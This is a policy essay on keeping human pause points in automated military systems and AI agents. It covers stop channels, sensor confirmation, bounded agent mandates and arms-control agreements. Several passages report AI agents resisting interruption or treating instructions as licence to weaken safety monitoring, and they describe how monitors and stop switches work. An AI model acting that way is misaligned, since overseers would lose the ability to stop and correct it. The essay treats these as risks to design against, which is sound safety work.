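In 1914 the Kaiser could halt his army but could not send it east, because the General Staff had stopped keeping a plan for that. A plan divided into separate parts would let a leader order one step without the rest, and each part would include a way to reverse it. The armies that stood down in 1913 had taken only steps that their governments could undo.

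In software, the main requirement is that no order triggers another without the knowledge of the person giving it. In 2003 an order to ready a Patriot battery's launchers had an effect that the person giving it didn't know about. Each order could carry a list of everything it will trigger, and staff could check the list in an exercise by running the plan forwards and backwards and timing both.

Keeping several plans ready takes work, and a staff will drop the ones it does not expect to use. Generals may also prefer not to give civilians partial options, and Van Evera suspects the Russian staff of this. A head of government who wants such options should ask to see them in peacetime. Even if those options are ready, an enemy might mistake a limited step for the first stage of a full attack and respond to the attack it expects.

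The United States requires two different kinds of sensor to agree on a missile warning. Independent confirmation would extend this rule to other automated systems. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 readings. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million readings. But if 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms come from something that also causes a false alarm in the second, both will be wrong about 11 times in a million.

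The 1979 test scenario was a shared cause of this kind. A state should therefore check whether the sensors share computers, software or a communications line, as well as whether one detects heat and the other uses radio waves. If an AI agent merges the sensors' reports before anyone sees them, the agent is also a shared cause.

Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack also means missing some real attacks. If each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will detect the same attack only about 90 percent of the time. An enemy who blinds one sensor blocks the response entirely, unless the rule allows a person to act on the other sensor alone.

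### A stop channel the agent cannot reach

An off switch is of little use if it depends on the agent to shut itself down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, points out that a capable enough agent can evade or resist attempts to interrupt it. The stop channel should therefore run through equipment that the agent cannot change, and staff should test it in exercises.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that can track and stop the AI models running in the company's research. The details appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the company's account. An agent has to send repeated requests to the computers that run its model. Once someone marks a job as stopped, those computers refuse the agent's next request, whatever it is trying to do. The model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a decision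 to stop or pause a job because the computers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

The design also follows the rule on lost contact. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it. However, one fault can stop all of the company's frontier research. A laboratory can survive that, but a fleet in battle might not survive a similar shutdown of its systems.

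Thirty-five seconds is fast for a laboratory, but two weapons trading a blow every two seconds would exchange 17 more in that time. The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop, so a faster switch would not have shortened whatever part of the September delay people spent deciding. OpenAI has also reduced what an agent can do before anyone stops it. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

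A drone that carries its model on board has no central computer to refuse its requests. It would need an interlock, a separate device between the agent and the weapon that passes on a firing command only while the interlock holds a valid permission. The interlock adds weight and requires secret codes. An enemy who stole the codes could disarm a whole force, so armies will have to protect the stop channel about as carefully as the launch order.

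Testing is the easiest part to neglect. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the Pentagon adopted a principle in 2020 that its AI should be "governable", which includes having a way to deactivate it. The paper also calls for stress tests under simulated combat conditions. NTI proposes regular, comprehensive, independent reviews of nuclear systems and warns that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed. Such a review could include giving an unannounced stop order and measuring how long the system takes to become harmless.

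### What an interpreting agent needs as well

These rules are easiest to apply to software that follows fixed instructions. An agent built on a language model also has to interpret its orders, so the orders should include their purpose as well as their limits. "Keep the network running" gives an agent some guidance in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas "defeat the attack" could justify almost anything. But a purpose alone is not enough. In October 2026 OpenAI reported cases in which agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The limits should therefore explicitly bar the agent from changing its monitoring, its own permissions or the stop channel, and separate software should enforce this.

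An agent should also report before it acts at the limits of its authority. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent stops and refers the decision to a person when a rule prohibits the action outright, when nobody could undo it, or when the agent is unsure whether the action is allowed. The agent's report describes the intended action, the rule that stopped it, and its reasoning about whether the action was permissible.

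Engineers can enforce the first two conditions from outside the agent with a list of forbidden and irreversible actions. The third depends on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, and an agent that confidently misreads its orders will report nothing. If an agent reports too much, the officer may start approving everything by habit. A second AI system could look for cases the first one missed, but this takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

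The armed forces have to test whether the agent obeys a stop order. One successful test proves little, since language models can answer the same question differently each time. If an agent obeys 300 stop orders out of 300, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it would disobey fewer than 1 in 100 under the same conditions. The tests should include stops in the middle of an action and stops that make the mission fail. Testers also have to repeat the tests after each model update, because the new version may behave differently.

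### One false alarm under two mandates

Suppose a navy uses an AI agent to defend the network that manages its supplies. The agent's first mandate reads: "Defend the supply network. If a foreign state attacks it, stop the attack and disable the systems responsible, in proportion to the damage."

A second version applies the nine rules:

- The purpose is to keep the supply network running. Punishing or deterring an attacker is not part of the task.
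- The agent may block traffic and disconnect the navy's own computers. After 200 disconnections it must stop and ask the duty officer.
- It may not touch any computer outside the network. It may propose a counter-attack to the officer, with its evidence and reasoning.
- The officer may approve a counter-attack only after 15 minutes, the time within which nearly all officers finished their assessment in drills. A source other than the network's own records must also point to an attack.
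- Each counter-attack may do at most half the damage that the navy has suffered. Together, they may disable no more than 20 computers a day.
- If the agent loses contact with the officer, it may keep defending within its limits, but any approval to counter-attack lapses.
- The officer can reverse each block or disconnection separately.
- The mandate expires after seven days unless a senior officer renews it.
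- The officer can cut off the agent from a separate console, and staff test this every month.

In a made-up example, a faulty software update at two in the morning makes 400 of the navy's computers send large amounts of data to an old address. The address now belongs to a company in a rival state, so the traffic looks like theft. The rival also has an automated defense, and each side takes 20 seconds to act. Under the first mandate, the agent begins by disabling ten computers, and every later reply by either side is 1.1 times as large as the one before. The duty officer needs ten minutes to find the cause.

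| Time | First mandate | Second mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:20 | The agent disables 10 of the rival's computers | The agent blocks the traffic, disconnects 200 of the navy's computers and asks the officer about the rest |
| 02:00:40 | The rival disables 11 of the navy's computers | No reply, because nobody has attacked the rival |
| 02:05 | The two sides have disabled about 320 computers | 200 computers are still offline while the officer calls the contractor |
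| 02:10 | They have disabled about 1,640, and the officer finds the faulty update | The officer finds the faulty update and starts reconnecting the computers |

Under the first mandate, by the time the officer learns the truth, more than half of the disabled computers are the navy's own, and the rival has good evidence of an unprovoked attack. The officer can cut off the agent, but someone still has to persuade the rival that the attack was a mistake.

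Most of the difference comes from forbidding the agent to touch foreign computers. If the navy had insisted on automatic counter-attacks but kept its reply ratio at 0.5, the agent would have started by disabling five computers. Against a rival replying at 1.1, the exchange would have ended after about 23 computers had been disabled across both sides. That is far fewer than 1,640, but the navy would still have attacked a state that had done nothing.

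The second mandate does worse if the attack is real. Suppose blocking the traffic does not help and the attacker is erasing ten of the connected computers a minute. By 02:10 the navy has lost about 100 of the 200 that the agent left online, unless the officer approved more disconnections sooner. The limit of 200 keeps the agent from shutting down the navy's whole supply system by mistake, but it also leaves computers connected that a real attacker can erase.

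### Attacks during the hold

An enemy who knows about a hold can try to do all its damage before the hold ends. How much this matters depends on what the defender stands to lose by waiting. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, f the share of mistaken strikes that the hold prevents, M the harm from a mistaken strike, and L the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. The hold is worth having if

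(1 − p) × f × M > p × L.

Suppose the hold prevents half of all mistaken strikes. In peacetime, if only one alarm in ten is real, the hold is worthwhile as long as waiting when an alarm is real does less than 4.5 times the harm of a mistaken strike. In a war, nine alarms in ten might be real, and the hold is then worthwhile only if waiting does less than about a twentieth of the harm of a mistaken strike. A state could reasonably use a long hold in peacetime and a shorter one once fighting has begun, provided that a person makes the change.

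The calculation leaves out deterrence. Osonde Osoba, in Erskine's collection, describes a hypothetical case in which an inefficient review process lengthens a state's decision time and so weakens its ability to deter an attack. This matters most for a state whose forces might not survive the delay, so a state that adopts a hold also needs to disperse and protect its forces.

### Getting around the limits

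Attackers who know the limit may also stay just below it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests measuring escalation in a way that detects subtler forms of aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. A state can also add up small attacks over weeks, or vary the limit at random so that nobody can safely stay just under it. But with a random limit, the state's own crews will not know exactly when their system will stop.

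More important, the limits in the second mandate apply mostly to the automated system. People can still choose to respond to an enemy who stays below the threshold for an automatic response. The problem would be much worse if the limits also stopped commanders from acting, or if commanders had grown so used to automation that they no longer knew how to respond without it.

Commanders may switch the rules off. They sometimes have good reasons, since a hold that made sense in port could get a crew killed under attack. A design that allows no exceptions will probably lose the support of its users, who may find unrecorded ways around it. A better design would let a commander suspend a rule for an hour at a time, with a second officer's agreement and an automatic message to headquarters. Independent reviewers could then see how often this happened. If crews suspend the same rule in every exercise,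 the rule or the training is wrong.

The message to headquarters would not help much in a war that leaders want to fight quickly, because they can order every limit removed. If the state adopted its rules alone, it has nobody outside to object. A physical interlock takes longer to remove than a line of software, and its removal is harder to hide from the state's own officials.

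## What can rivals agree on to keep time for talks?

A state that slows its own automated replies may just become slower than its rival. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both are worse off than if they had cooperated.

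The table shows this with made-up numbers. Each of two states chooses whether its forces wait for a human decision before replying to an attack. A's result is listed first.

| | B waits | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by waiting. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by waiting. So A automates, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when they could have had 3 by both waiting. Unlike a driver in the game of chicken, neither state gains by giving way when the other does not.

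Being able to see what the other side is doing helps if the two states expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose they choose each year whether to automate, and each automates for good once it finds that the other has done so. A state that cheats gains a point a year until the other side notices and loses a point a year afterwards. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the arrangement collapses anyway, for example because of a war, the cheater can expect to come out behind if its rival would notice within three years, but ahead if its rival would need four. If the chance of collapse is above 50 percent, the cheater can expect to come out ahead even if its rival would notice after one year.

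A shared limit can reduce the temptation to be the only fast side, without either side having to threaten punishment. If both sides keep their forces so far apart that a surprise attack achieves little, being the only fast side might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. A then does better by waiting if it is more than two-thirds sure that B is waiting too. Each side still needs some way to check on the other.

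### The hotline and its unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to send, decode and translate. To save time, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, since written messages are harder to mistranslate and give leaders time to think.

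The hotline's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson cleared up a possible misunderstanding by using the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the planes were in the air, and Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria.

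A crisis link helps only if both sides use it. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officers have argued that crisis links would encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast.

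In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their armies to warn it, and India publicly admitted the mistake only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. If it had set its forces to respond automatically to any incoming missile, they would have fired long before India explained.

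### Ships that keep their distance, and notice of launches

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. Five years later the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to stay well clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Officers from both navies would meet every year to review complaints.

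Dangerous incidents became less common, although relations were also improving for other reasons. The agreement had a harder test in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war, and most captains kept to the rules. It suited both navies because neither gained from an accidental collision and officers on the spot could see violations. It was less useful against deliberate orders, as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters the Soviet Union claimed.

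Launch notifications are meant to prevent false alarms. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before they test a long-range ballistic missile, giving the date, launch area and expected impact area. The notice has to reach the radar crews, which Norway's did not in 1995. When Russia suspended New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices. The treaty, which was the last to cap the two largest arsenals, has since expired, as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) notes. A more ambitious plan from 2000, for a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, was never carried out.

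### Adapting these tools to machines

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on CATALINK, a crisis network meant to connect several governments and keep working when ordinary communications fail. The network would help leaders in a situation like Leys's Pacific scenario, where fighting has destroyed most of their links. But leaders need minutes or hours to write and weigh a message, so their automated forces would already have to be holding fire.

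Rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles could preserve some time for talks. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea agreement, but no rival powers are known to have signed one. Remotely piloted aircraft already strain the existing rules, which assume that crews can see and radio each other. In March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water.

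In 1972, American negotiators rejected a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances and let captains judge what "well clear" meant. A rule for machines would probably need to specify a distance. Two drone boats heading toward each other, each at 20 meters a second, close a gap of 500 meters in 12.5 seconds. To give people five minutes to respond, the boats would have to stop and request instructions when they were 12 kilometers apart. That is easy in open ocean but impossible in a narrow strait, where the rule would have to limit speed or exclude some vehicles.

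The agreement could also reserve a radio signal for asking the other side's vehicles to stop approaching. An enemy might fake or abuse that signal, so it should never switch off a vehicle's defenses.

### What governments had promised by December 2026

None of the AI commitments in this table is a binding treaty.

| Text | Who accepted it | Who did not | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Other nuclear states were not part of it | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
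| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states | 9 against, 44 abstaining | AI in nuclear command and communications |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | United States, China | Principles for military AI |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Others were not part of it | "Major" military actions |
| Weapons convention decision, November 2026 | Adopted by consensus | | Further talks on autonomous weapons until 2028 |
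| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | | Human control of AI in general |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The statement is narrower than Britain and France's earlier promise because it allows software to assess a warning and recommend a launch, as long as a person decides.

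Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further by demanding human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command and communications system. It also urges nuclear states that have not yet done so to publish policies explaining how they will keep that control. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted no, so China must have abstained.

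Britain, France and the United States thus voted against a text close to their own policy. The most likely reason is that they are willing to set such a rule for themselves but don't want the General Assembly to set it for them. The United States backed a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor a year later, and its explanation of the second vote supports this reading. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The successor passed by 167 votes to 5. It led to the first UN meeting on military AI, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as an informal exchange in Geneva in June.

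Support from the great powers has also shrunk at the REAIM summits, conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both the United States and China endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the next, in Seoul in 2024, and neither signed the one in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Delegates there said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts.

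The United States and China have had more success with each other. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from both governments, although the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

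Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that both leaders agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. How much the agreement covers depends on what counts as "major". A bombing campaign clearly does, but jamming a ship's radar probably doesn't, and an automated exchange is more likely to begin with an action of that size.

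### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly to protect civilians. The talks also matter for pause points because drafts have included limits on where and how long such weapons may operate.

The convention's 128 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 countries favored a legally binding text.

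According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft at about two in the morning on the last night said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the outcome and reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement".

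Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. It might help civilians a good deal, but it would do less to slow a clash between great powers, since the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

### Britain's proposal

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree on a Manchester Compact when Britain presides over it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. The most relevant is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", which is close to a description of a pause point. The others concern disclosure of risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

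The proposal does not mention weapons or nuclear command, and Britain had voted against resolution 80/23 a year earlier. Burnham was reacting mainly to the prospect of AI that improves itself without human involvement. He told members of Parliament that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). G20 members have agreed on AI, but so far only on loose terms. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that China and Russia both backed an American framework in September. A compact that included real inspections or covered armed forces would require much more of them.

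### What a rival can check

Agreements about places and movements are easier to check than agreements about who or what makes a decision.

| Promise | How a rival could check it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Keep autonomous vehicles out of a zone | Radar, satellites, patrols | Whether a vehicle at the edge has a person in control |
| Announce exercises and missile tests | Compare the notice with what happens | The purpose of the exercise |
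| Keep bombers or missiles off high alert | Satellites for bombers, inspections for missiles | How fast crews could restore the alert |
| Wait a set time before replying | Time the reply in a real incident | Whether anyone used the wait to think |
| Keep a human in the loop | Almost nothing from outside | Who decided, and on what information |
| Use a low reply ratio | Only a pattern over many incidents | The current setting, which can change overnight |

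Rivals can use response times to catch a broken promise of human review, but not to confirm that the promise was kept. If a ship answers jamming in two seconds, nobody weighed the reply. A slower reply could still be automatic, because a programmer can add a ten-minute timer to a fully automatic system.

In January 1994, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Neither could check whether the other had changed its settings, and crews could reload the old targets within seconds or minutes. The agreement had some political value but gave neither side more time in a crisis. Limits on software for autonomous weapons would be hard to verify for the same reason, since the owner could replace the code soon after an inspection. Few armies would allow the inspection anyway, because anyone who knows exactly what triggers a system can set it off or avoid it.

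In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favor a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested checking records instead of software. For each attack, a state would record who approved it and what they saw. It would keep the record secret but immediately give an international body a hash, a short code computed from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered it. After a disputed attack, inspectors could ask for the record and compare the codes. They could then catch a government that had rewritten its logs. Matching codes would not prove that the record was true to begin with, or that the person who approved the attack had thought about it. Inspectors would also arrive days after the shooting, although they might still help a government show that an attack had been a mistake.

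The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks among nuclear states on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. If a firebreak were a separate device, like the interlock on a drone, inspectors could at least confirm that it was there, but one written into software would be as hard to verify as the rest of the code.

### Would a promise hold in a crisis?

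Sceptics can point to an earlier rule that required submarines to pause before sinking merchant ships. Under agreements of 1930 and 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe, unless the ship had resisted or refused to stop. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany all accepted this. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to sink. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule that forbids automatic replies to a drone swarm would require a crew to accept more danger to allow more time for a decision, much as the earlier rule did.

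Repeated-game reasoning leads to the same conclusion. States keep costly promises because they value future cooperation, and a government that expects war this week no longer values it. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 similarly became far more violent when it knew which turn would be the last.

A broken promise can still be useful to the other side if the breach is visible. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military transparency, states must explain unusual troop movements when a neighbor asks. In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia about the forces near its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded less than two weeks later. The rule did not restrain Russia, but Russia's silence warned anyone who had doubted its intentions. Breaking a promise of human control gives no such warning, because a government can do it without anyone outside noticing.

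The agreements with the best record prevent accidents that neither side wants. Captains in the crowded Mediterranean of 1973 did not want to start a war by collision, so they gave up little by following the rules. Minimum distances for drones would depend on the same interest. They could give two navies time to work out why a drone that had lost its satellite signal was heading for a warship, though they would not stop a navy that had decided to attack.
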